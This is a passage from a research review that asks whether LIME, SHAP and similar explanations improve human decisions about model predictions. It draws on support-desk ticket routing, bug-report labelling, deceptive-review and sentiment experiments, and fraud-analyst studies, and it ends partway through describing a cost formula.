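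They also surveyed the 30 support staff about the system in general, and 14 responded. Eleven agreed that the system was useful, 11 agreed that its assignments were trustworthy, and all 14 would recommend it to other companies. Two disagreed that it was useful, but one of them wrote that it was useful and that a wrong assignment caused delays when nobody knew which team should have the ticket or when the other team refused it. Listing the words that led the system to choose the wrong team doesn't solve either problem.

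Another participant wrote that the system should not use general words such as "problem" to choose a team. This comment doesn't count as a success for LIME, because it comes from the general survey, in which nobody was judging word lists. Another comment in that survey suggested that the system should explain which keywords it used. The person who objected to "problem" may have guessed its influence from the tickets that arrived. Aktas and Yilmaz do not report whether the guess was right. TF-IDF gives common words low values, so "problem" may have mattered less than the participant thought. Generating LIME lists for a few of the misrouted tickets would have been a quick way to check.

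### Fourteen people judge 130 assignments

The same 14 people then took a second survey, about explanations. Aktas and Yilmaz randomly picked ten tickets that each person had handled in the previous week, or five if the person had no more. Of the resulting 130 assignments, 13 were wrong. For each ticket, the participant saw the text, the team IssueTAG had chosen, and a LIME chart of the six most influential words with their weights for or against that team.

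Participants answered "yes" for 123 of the 130 explanations (95%) when asked whether the explanation helped them understand the assignment. They also rated how trustworthy each assignment was, given the ticket and the explanation:

| Rating of the assignment | Correct assignments | Wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 109 | 10 |
| Not sure | 8 | 2 |
| Untrustworthy or very untrustworthy | 0 | 1 |
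| Total | 117 | 13 |

The 95% figure measures whether people felt the explanations helped. The question mentions understanding, but nobody tested participants' understanding, which could have been done by asking them to predict where IssueTAG would send a slightly different ticket.

The trust ratings were a weak indicator of which assignments were right. Participants trusted 93% of the correct assignments and 77% (10 out of 13) of the wrong ones. With so few wrong assignments, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if people trusted both kinds equally. The 95% confidence interval for the 77% figure runs from roughly 50% to 92%. Both calculations treat the ratings as independent, although 14 people gave all of them and some people are more trusting than others.

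A rating of "trustworthy" gave almost no information about whether an assignment was correct. Of the 119 assignments that participants trusted, 109 (92%) were correct, compared with 90% in the whole sample. Doubt was more informative, since 3 of the 11 assignments that participants did not trust were wrong. However, checking only those 11 would still have missed 10 of the 13 errors.

Aktas and Yilmaz suggest that participants trusted the wrong assignments because the tickets lacked necessary information, so a person would have made the same or a similar mistake. That is plausible, and LIME's lists could not have supplied the missing information. But the participants had handled these tickets the week before, and some may have forwarded a misrouted ticket themselves and still remembered the error. If they chose "trustworthy", they may have meant that the mistake was understandable, not that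 the assignment was right.

The later survey had no comparison group that saw the same tickets without word lists, so we can't tell whether the lists raised trust in the incorrect assignments, lowered it or made no difference. The earlier survey can't provide that comparison because it measured the share of people who agreed that the system's assignments were trustworthy in general, which was 79%. The later survey measured the share of particular assignments that participants trusted, which was 92%.

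A proper comparison would not have been hard to set up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 77% to 50%, researchers need about 50 wrong assignments with explanations and 50 without. IssueTAG routed about 380 tickets a day and got about 17% of them wrong, or about 64 a day, so two days of tickets would have been enough. To measure decisions instead of opinions, Softtech could also have shown word lists for a random half of new tickets and used its records to compare how quickly staff forwarded the misrouted ones and how often they chose the right team.

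The sample also had a lower error rate than staff normally see (10% instead of 17%), even though they had asked for explanations mainly because of errors.

LIME wasn't strictly necessary here, because IssueTAG uses a linear classifier on TF-IDF values. Aktas and Yilmaz could have taken a similar list for a single ticket directly from the classifier, although they regard such a model as unreadable.

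### The "telegram" case

Participants rated only one of the 130 assignments as untrustworthy, and that assignment was wrong. The ticket contained the word "telegram", which staff at the bank use in connection with creating a credit account. On the list for the team IssueTAG chose, "telegram" had a large negative weight, but not large enough to change the outcome. Aktas and Yilmaz then produced a list for the team IssueTAG ranked second, which was the right one. On that list, "telegram" had the largest positive weight. They argue that the participant could have corrected the assignment if she had seen both lists.

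She might well have done so. Although she was right to doubt the assignment, her comment also shows how easily people misread a word weight. She wrote that "telegram" was an important term and should have counted for the assignment instead of against it. The classifier had treated the word correctly, and following her advice literally would have made it even more confident in the wrong team. She seems to have taken the negative weight to mean that IssueTAG undervalued the word, when it meant that the word pointed to some other team.

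Aktas and Yilmaz propose, as future work, letting staff improve the classifier by commenting on its explanations. A comment such as "this word should count more" is ambiguous unless the person also names the team it should count for.

Showing the second-ranked team's list is a sensible idea, but one case can't establish that it works, particularly as Aktas and Yilmaz describe a ticket on which the first choice was already known to be wrong. On most tickets the first choice is right, and a second list would give staff reasons to choose the wrong team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that IssueTAG misroutes 17 of 100 tickets and the second list leads staff to correct 8 of them. If it also leads them to move one in ten of the other 83, they spoil about 8 correct assignments, which cancels the benefit. A trial would therefore have to include tickets that the system had routed correctly.

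### Three researchers rate 3,090 issues

A much larger study used software issues instead of IT tickets, and researchers rated the explanations instead of operators. Ledel and Herbold (2022) registered the study's plan and the results they expected in advance, in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, and later carried it out with a third researcher. A fine-tuned transformer labelled 3,090 issues from 38 open-source projects as bugs or not bugs. It was right 94% of the time, so about 185 of its predictions were wrong.

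All three researchers rated a LIME and a SHAP explanation for every issue. Ledel and Herbold defined four qualities for them to judge:

| Quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Related | The important words fit the prediction, according to a published definition of a bug |
| Unambiguous | The words have a clear meaning, or appear in their correct sense |
| Contextual | The important words are connected with one another |
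| Insightful | The explanation offers insight into how the model works |

Each quality earned +1, 0 or −1, so an explanation could score between −4 and 4. The researchers then averaged the three raters' scores.

The median rating was clearly positive for both methods, at 2.0 for LIME and 2.67 for SHAP. SHAP's lead is statistically significant but small, and one of the three raters showed no preference. In its summary of the finished study, the University of Passau attributes SHAP's advantage to less ambiguity and more context. SHAP's explanations had these qualities because the version in the study could highlight phrases, while LIME listed single words. For one issue, LIME's four most important words were "it", "same", "create" and "connection", whereas SHAP's list included "the connection might change".

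This ranking is the opposite of what Heo and Lee found when they measured faithfulness, but the two results are compatible because a phrase is easier to read than an isolated word whether or not the model relied on it. The comparison also wasn't blind. The researchers had planned to randomize and record which explanation a rater saw first, but they had to drop that analysis because SHAP's phrases revealed which method was which. The raters could therefore tell which method their own registered plan had predicted would do better.

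The "insightful" rating comes closest to measuring understanding, though it is still the rater's own impression. It correlated more strongly with "related" than with any other quality (0.69 for LIME and 0.75 for SHAP), which suggests that raters felt they understood the model best when the listed words matched their idea of a bug. But a list full of form headings would be highly insightful precisely because those words have so little to do with bugs. The raters also reported that they could often make sense of an unclear list by filling in the gaps from their own knowledge, so part of the insight in those cases came from them.

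### Good marks for wrong predictions

As at Softtech, wrong predictions often came with explanations that people liked. Explanations of wrong predictions scored lower on average than those of correct ones, but most scores were still positive, and about a fifth were above 3 out of a possible 4.

How much the score fell depended on the kind of error. The researchers fitted a linear model to the scores, and its coefficients allow a comparison between right and wrong predictions of each label:

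| Model's label | Coefficient when right | Coefficient when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.658 | 0.400 | 0.26 |
| Not a bug | 0.629 | −0.780 | 1.41 |

When the model wrongly labelled something a bug, its explanation scored almost as well as for a real bug. When it missed a real bug, the score dropped by 1.4 points. This is probably because words such as "error" or "fails" are convincing evidence of a bug even when the issue is something else, while few words would justify labelling an obvious fault as anything else. If priority works the same way, the explanation for a false alarm would look convincing to an operator, while the explanation for an outage with a low priority would look odd. That would be useful, since missed outages do more harm than false alarms. However, nobody has tested this on tickets, and the linear model accounts for only 7% of the variation in scores.

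It also matters whether the raters knew the right answer. Ledel and Herbold's registered plan states that raters would not see an issue's true label, but their published article states that they did. The article lists several departures from the plan but not this one, so one of the two statements may be a mistake.

The study can't show that a word list alerts people to errors. If the raters saw the true label, they may have scored the explanations of missed bugs lower because they knew the predictions were wrong, which an operator wouldn't know. If they didn't see it, the lower scores are more encouraging, because something in the explanation or the issue text must have made them suspicious. But it may have been the text alone, since the raters read the whole issue and knew the definition of a bug.

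### How much the ratings depend on the rater

The three raters' agreement on individual explanations was low by the usual statistical standards, and the scores of any two raters were at best moderately correlated. When they discussed why, they found that two of them had judged all ten highlighted items. The third had given more weight to the top of the list and ignored weak items at the bottom if the first few were enough to explain the prediction. Both are reasonable ways to read a word list, and operators would probably differ in the same way.

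Two of the raters also gave slightly higher scores as they worked through the issues, with estimated increases of 0.3 and 0.6 points between the first issue and the last. The larger increase is nearly as big as the difference between the LIME and SHAP medians, but it doesn't bias that comparison because raters saw both explanations together. However, if a support desk surveys its operators a few months after introducing word lists, some of the improvement may be due to habit.

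For this reason, the researchers advise against trusting small studies of explanations. Their own study covered 3,090 issues, enough to estimate precisely what its three raters thought, but three other raters could have thought differently. The Softtech study had 14 participants with experience of the work, but only 13 wrong assignments.

Time pressure is another difference. Ledel and Herbold expected each issue to take five to ten minutes to rate. A clerk at IsBank needed about 30 seconds to read a ticket and choose a team. An explanation that takes several minutes to understand may be useless to someone who has half a minute for the whole ticket.

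### No ratings of priority explanations

Searches found no study in which operators judged explanations of a ticket's priority. The closest work is by Folino, Guarascio and colleagues, who show a LIME explanation for a customer-support ticket labelled critical. They claim that such explanations are useful to operators but report no ratings by operators. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* compares LIME, SHAP and two other methods on a model that ranks security alerts by priority, using data from a Tallinn University of Technology security centre. Those alerts are records of suspicious network traffic rather than people's descriptions of a problem.

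The results from Softtech may not apply to predicted priorities, because routing errors are easier to notice than priority errors. If IssueTAG sends a ticket to the wrong team, somebody on that team opens it and sees that it doesn't belong there. Softtech's staff phoned to demand explanations when this happened. The ticket's history also records which team eventually solved the problem, so researchers can tell which assignments were wrong.

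Operators would be more likely to ask about false alarms, which interrupt their work, than about tickets given too low a priority. Those tickets wait unnoticed, and when they are closed, the record doesn't show that they should have come first. If a desk explained only the tickets that operators asked about, it would rarely explain the missed outages.

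## Whether explanations improve decisions in controlled experiments

The Softtech survey had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether LIME's word lists improved decisions. In controlled experiments, researchers show some people only the model's prediction and others the prediction with an explanation, and count how many answers each group gets right. The experiments closest to ticket work used short texts such as hotel and beer reviews, so they are evidence about ticket priority only by analogy.

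### Accepting more is not the same as judging better

If over-reliance and under-reliance are both low enough, a person and a model can get more answers right together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

Suppose a classifier predicts the priority of 100 tickets and is right on 80. When the operator rejects a wrong prediction, she chooses the correct priority 60% of the time. When she rejects a right one, she always spoils it, since every other priority is wrong. Let a be the share of right predictions that she accepts and b the share of wrong ones, so b measures her over-reliance and 1 − a her under-reliance. The number of tickets with the correct priority at the end is

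80a + 0.6 × 20 × (1 − b) = 80a + 12(1 − b).

The table gives invented percentages for her results without a word list, with a list that mostly persuades her, and with a list that exposes the classifier's errors.

| What she sees | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Predictions accepted in total | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 95% | 75% | 91.0 | 79.0 |
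| Prediction and a persuasive list | 98% | 85% | 95.4 | 80.2 |
| Prediction and a list that exposes errors | 95% | 40% | 84.0 | 83.2 |

If she would get 75 tickets right without help, seeing the prediction alone improves her work, but the desk would do better by applying every prediction automatically, which gets 80 right. With the persuasive list, she gets just over 80 right. She catches fewer of the classifier's mistakes, but she also wrongly changes fewer of its correct predictions, which are four times as common. With the list that exposes errors, she accepts the fewest predictions and gets the most tickets right. A researcher who measured only how often operators followed the classifier would therefore rank the three situations in almost the reverse order of their accuracy.

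Counting correct tickets also treats all errors as equally harmful. With the persuasive list, the operator wrongly changes 2.4 fewer correct predictions than with the prediction alone, but she leaves 1.2 more of the classifier's errors uncorrected. If those errors are outages that the classifier marked as low priority, and each does more than twice the harm of a wrongly changed prediction, the list makes the desk worse off even though more tickets are correct. Experiments therefore need to report a and b separately, but many report only accuracy.

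### The average over a hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the model alone and the two together. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, much as an operator would.

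Vaccaro and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but there were signs of publication bias, so the published studies may exaggerate this difference. People with a model did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so on average there was no complementary performance.

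Explanations made no visible difference to either comparison:

| Comparison | Without explanations (228 results) | With explanations (142 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the better of the two | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Together against the person alone | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give explanations less attention, which goes a little further than the data support. The two columns mostly contain different tasks and different people, so the comparison could hide a benefit if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks. An average of zero could also combine explanations that help with others that harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few studies to detect such patterns. Still, if explanations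 usually brought a large benefit, the 142 results should show some sign of it.

The benefit of combining people with a model depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people beat the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the model beat people, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the model was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the model's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, still below the model's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

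This is fairly good news for desks like IsBank's, where the clerks had been slightly more accurate than IssueTAG. At a desk with an accurate classifier and hurried or inexperienced operators, human review is less likely to raise average accuracy, with or without word lists. Review may still be worthwhile there if operators catch the rare, serious mistakes.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered 44 studies from nine papers and found explanations more effective for text than for tables, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). This is mildly encouraging, since tickets are text. But it doesn't settle whether a support desk should show explanations, because they could be more effective for text than for tables and still improve decisions no more than the prediction alone.

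### Deceptive hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the experiment most favourable to word highlights. Online workers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. The model, a linear classifier on word counts, was 87% accurate on 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

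In the condition closest to a LIME display, people saw the predicted label and the ten words with the largest weights, shaded by importance. The weights came directly from the linear model, so the list was guaranteed to be faithful to the model and LIME was unnecessary.

| Help shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
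| Predicted label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Shaded words raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the label alone, which is a large effect. It would be easy to conclude that the words helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, but the paper's other figures suggest a different explanation. People who saw the shaded words followed 78.7% of the predictions. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction is automatically right, so

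accuracy: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725,

predictions followed: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787.

Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 0.74, so people accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant in this condition. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the predictions at random would have been 71.2% accurate, almost the same as the 72.5% in the experiment. The words seem to have raised accuracy mainly because people who saw them were more willing to follow a model that was much better at the task than they were.

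Two other results fit this reading. One sentence about the model's accuracy did at least as well as the shaded words. When Lai and Tan shaded words at random, people still followed the model more often than when they saw only the label (73.4% of the time). They followed it even more often with the real words shaded, so the content of the explanation had some effect.

Lai and Tan also shaded words without showing the predicted label. This improved accuracy slightly, but the shading was of little use to people who didn't know why the words mattered. Seeing three example reviews beforehand may have helped. One participant had noticed many occurrences of "my" in the deceptive example and looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

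*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of such tasks. It reanalyzes two earlier experiments, one on deceptive text and one on whether a text was positive or negative. For deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. They had room to help because people without an explanation did little better than they could have by knowing only how common each answer was. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that contain the information they lack. An IT desk that did this might find that its operators already know what "offline" means but often don't know how many people use a particular server.

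### When people are as good as the model

In earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model alone would have done better. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) saw this as a weakness. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was a co-author.

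Two of the three tasks resemble a ticket desk's use of LIME more closely than any other experiment described here. People decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were mainly positive or negative. A fine-tuned transformer made the predictions, and the highlighted words came from LIME. Each person judged 50 reviews, of which the model got 42 right, and learned after each one whether the answer was correct. Each condition had about 100 people. They earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't reach by copying the model.

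The comparison group saw the prediction and the model's confidence, which is a stricter test than a comparison with the prediction alone. The confidence score was quite informative, since the model was wrong on seven of the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident and on one of the other 25.

On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. With LIME's highlights for the predicted label added, they reached 88%. Calculated from the published spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about 0.6. A substantial benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for these reviews. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews either.

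The near-zero average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, like the persuasive list in the 100-ticket example. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the model's mistakes was 5% higher with highlights than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so people learned to rely on the model less.

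They also tried to make the explanations less one-sided. In one version, LIME highlighted words for both labels in different colours. In another, it did so only when the model's confidence was low. A third replaced LIME's words with phrases that one of the researchers had picked as the most convincing evidence for each label. None of these was significantly better than showing the confidence alone. The hand-picked phrases looked more sensible than LIME's words, but people were still no more accurate, which suggests that a better version of LIME might not solve the problem.

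People liked the explanations, however. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases said the model's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, so the favourable ratings at Softtech are weak evidence that anyone there made better decisions.

Operators differ from these participants in ways that could matter. Most participants had no special knowledge of the task, unlike fraud analysts or support staff. They found out immediately when the model was wrong, whereas an operator may never hear about a ticket that waited too long. Their tasks also had only two labels, so anyone who spotted a wrong prediction knew the right answer. An operator who doubts a P3 still has to choose between P1, P2 and P4, so even if the list exposed every error,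 operators would correct only some of them.

### Law questions and other kinds of explanation

The third task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues used 20 questions from a practice book for the American law-school admission test. Each question had four possible answers, and participants took about a minute to answer it, compared with 17 seconds for a review. The model was 65% accurate, close to the 67% that people scored in a pilot study. Highlighted words can't convey a logical argument, so each explanation was one or two sentences in favour of an answer. The researchers shortened the book's explanations for correct answers and wrote the best argument they could for incorrect ones.

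Seeing the model's prediction and confidence raised people's accuracy by a fifth compared with having no help. Adding explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy, and when the model was wrong, an explanation supporting its answer made people less accurate.

An LLM could write such sentences for every ticket. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three styles of LLM-written explanation, one neutral and two meant to persuade to different degrees. People outperformed the model about as often with the neutral explanation as with the prediction alone, but less often with either persuasive style. An operator who reads a persuasive paragraph about why the payroll printer is a P1 may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake than one who sees only "P1".

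*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared how well people chose between two answers when given no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations gave no specific further benefit.

Some experiments have found that explanations do improve decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports such an improvement and cites a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival that also found one. Whether explanations would help a support desk depends on which features of a task make them useful, and whether setting a ticket's priority has those features.

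A support desk could also have an operator and the model judge each ticket independently, with another judgement settling any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this procedure with showing people a model's advice and an explanation, by reanalyzing 16 conditions of the latter kind with 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the independent procedure raised it by three percentage points. Some of the data come from the experiments of Lai and Tan and of Bansal and colleagues, so the evidence is not all new. The procedure also takes more work, because somebody has to settle the disputed cases.

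### Do explanations help people predict the model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested people's understanding of a model, separately from their decisions, by asking them to predict what it would do. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In the other test, they saw a case and an edited version of it, and guessed whether the edit would change the prediction. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original case. Any improvement should come from the explanations, although practice could also contribute. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions so that students couldn't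 succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model had predicted it.

The texts were short excerpts from film reviews. The tables contained personal details like those in a census, and the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, students correctly guessed 63% of the model's predictions for text and 71% for tables. The table below shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after the explanations, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval.

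| Explanation | Film reviews | Income tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| A similar known case | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Edits that would change the prediction | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

Only LIME on tabular data gave a statistically significant improvement, and with ten results in the table, it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The intervals are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy on text by ten points or lowered it by nearly nine. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that LIME helps people understand a text classifier, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

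One of the film reviews shows how a word list can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant in the surrogate was 0.91. Anyone who added up the weights would have expected the prediction to stay positive. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students gave the right answer in only 7 of 13 attempts.

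Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME received the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, although it improved students' predictions of the model by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better when they rated an explanation higher, but they couldn't rule out a modest link.

### The cost of checking a prediction

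One reply to these disappointing results is that most of the explanations gave people no quick way to check the prediction. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that some tasks require more mental effort than others, and that some explanations are harder to check. They report evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance even when nothing forces people to think harder. Fok and Weld (2024) also link the problem to verification in *In Search of Verifiability*, and write in the subtitle that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance".

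Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prediction is right 80% of the time and a wrong label later delays the operator by 100 seconds. Accepting every prediction unchecked then loses her 20 seconds per ticket on average. If she can check a prediction only by working out the answer herself, which takes 60 seconds, she saves time by accepting everything. Now suppose an explanation lets her check reliably in 5 seconds. She spends 5 seconds on every prediction and another 60 on the one in five that is wrong, which averages 17 seconds. Checking is now faster than accepting everything, and she will catch more errors. But if she can do the whole task herself in 5 seconds, even this explanation has no effect.

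A wrong priority does not necessarily affect the operator as much as it affects the support desk. If a payroll office's ticket gets too low a priority, that office bears most of the harm. The operator may have very little trouble later, so she may accept the label even when checking it would be worthwhile for the company.

This argument helps explain several results. Beer reviews are quick to read, so highlights saved people little work. Deceptive reviews are hard to judge, but nobody can confirm that a review is fake by looking at the word "my", so the shaded words could persuade people but didn't help them check the prediction. The law questions are harder to reconcile with the argument. They took a minute each, and assessing a two-sentence explanation should have been quicker than working out the answer, yet the explanations brought no significant gain. This is probably because each explanation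 supported the model's answer, right or wrong, and readers who couldn't solve the problem couldn't easily tell sound reasoning from reasoning that was merely plausible.

So an explanation must both save time and look different when the prediction is wrong. If a tool predicts P1 because a print server has failed, and links to the server's status page, the operator can check the claim with one click. A LIME list with "urgent" and "payroll" at the top gives her no such quick check. To decide whether those words justify a P1, she needs to know how many people can't work and how soon they need the printer, the same information she would need to set the priority herself.

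### A ticket that takes seconds to read

Many tickets are no longer than a beer review. At four words a second, an operator reads a 60-word description in 15 seconds. A separate chart of six words and their weights adds several seconds, and she still has to read the ticket, because she can't tell from the word "offline" whether the printer is offline now or was offline yesterday. If explanations help by reducing the effort of checking a prediction, such a chart helps little with a short ticket.

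Bansal and colleagues used highlights inside the text because they take less time. In a pilot study, though, highlights for only the predicted label seemed to increase over-reliance more than highlights for both labels. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person could stop reading at a highlighted first sentence and miss a negative ending. For example, the payroll ticket might begin "URGENT: payroll printer offline" and end "no rush, we're using the one down the corridor". An operator who reads only the highlighted words would leave it at high priority.

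Highlights are more promising for long tickets. If somebody pastes in 1,200 words of error logs, reading them takes five minutes at the same speed, and a highlight on the line that reports a failed disk could save most of that time. But LIME's lists are also less stable for long texts unless the desk generates many more variants. A desk could reasonably try highlights on long tickets first, but it would have to check that repeated runs produce the same highlights and that operators still notice important lines that aren't highlighted.

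For some tickets, checking the text is not enough because it omits the decisive fact, such as tomorrow's payday. A word list might still help the operator indirectly. If "urgent" has almost all the weight, she could infer that the classifier found no evidence of how many people are affected, and call the payroll office. That would be a sensible use of LIME, but it requires her to work out from the list what information the classifier lacked. The participants in these experiments had nobody to call, so the results don't show whether operators would use a list this way.

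## Explanations in professional review queues

The people who judged beer and hotel reviews were mostly paid online workers. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of studies in this field recruit non-experts. The closest tests of LIME with trained staff come from fraud detection, where analysts review card payments that a model can't confidently approve or reject.

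### How a queue differs from an online experiment

Experience could make explanations either less or more useful. An experienced operator knows the desk's servers and users, so she may notice a wrong prediction without any explanation, and a word list would then add little. But she may also see that a listed word is only an office name, which an online worker couldn't know. Explanations did help non-experts in a defect-detection experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, where those who saw them scored 6.3 percentage points higher than those who saw only the model's output.

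Online workers may hurry, but unlike operators, they have no queue building up behind them. An operator who has seen a thousand word lists may have learned which ones accompany mistakes, or may have stopped reading them. An operator's mistake can also do more harm, such as leaving a payroll office without a printer, than an online worker's, which loses the worker a few cents.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fieldwork in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organization's network for attacks. Sorting security alerts is similar to setting a ticket's priority. In the centre studied, this work was frequent, repetitive and strongly shaped by local practice. Analysts gathered evidence from several systems, and the final decision depended on what they knew about the organization.

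The experiments in this section resemble a service desk to different degrees:

| Setting | Who decided | Pace | Repetition | Cost of an error to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service desk | Operators who know the desk | About 30 seconds per ticket at IsBank | Every working day | Complaints, if anyone notices |
| Fraud experiments | Three professional analysts | Around a minute per payment | Hundreds of payments each | None during the experiment |
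| Moderation experiment | 240 online workers | About ten minutes for at least ten rules | One session | Part of a bonus of up to $2 |
| Alert experiment | 12 security analysts, 12 students | About 20 seconds per alert | 16 alerts each | None |

### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations on a real fraud-detection system at an online retailer. A model made of many decision trees gives each payment a fraud score. Software approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high ones, so analysts mainly review the uncertain cases in between. A service desk would have a similar queue if it followed Gupta's rule and let software handle only tickets with confident predictions.

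Three professional analysts reviewed past payments in three stages. In the first stage they saw only the transaction data, such as addresses and purchase history. In the second they also saw the fraud score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent.

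| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

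The analysts were slowest but most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing the score cut their time by a quarter, but their accuracy fell to about chance level. They regained some accuracy with explanations, but none of the three explanation conditions differed significantly from the score alone. Pooling the three conditions gives a gain of about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 15, so it remains unclear whether explanations helped.

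The analysts liked LIME least, and rated it significantly below the other two methods on whether it helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect that its explanations were too alike. The model had 111 features, but only 34 appeared in LIME's lists, and one feature appeared in 90% of them. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45% of its lists. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) offers the same reason for LIME's weaker results with simulated fraud analysts. Word lists for tickets vary more because tickets contain different words, but if a classifier relies on a form heading, that heading could appear in nearly every list.

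### The same analysts in a more realistic experiment

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a new experiment with the same three analysts and the same fraud model. Several of the original researchers worked on it. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue. The analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Each condition had 500 payments, for a total of 3,500.

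There were also two fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's network address. If analysts did as well with these as with LIME, the content of LIME's lists wasn't helping them.

The main measure was money. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer three times its value, and that declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. A correctly approved payment is worth four times its value, since it includes the customer's later purchases. The loss from a set of decisions is then

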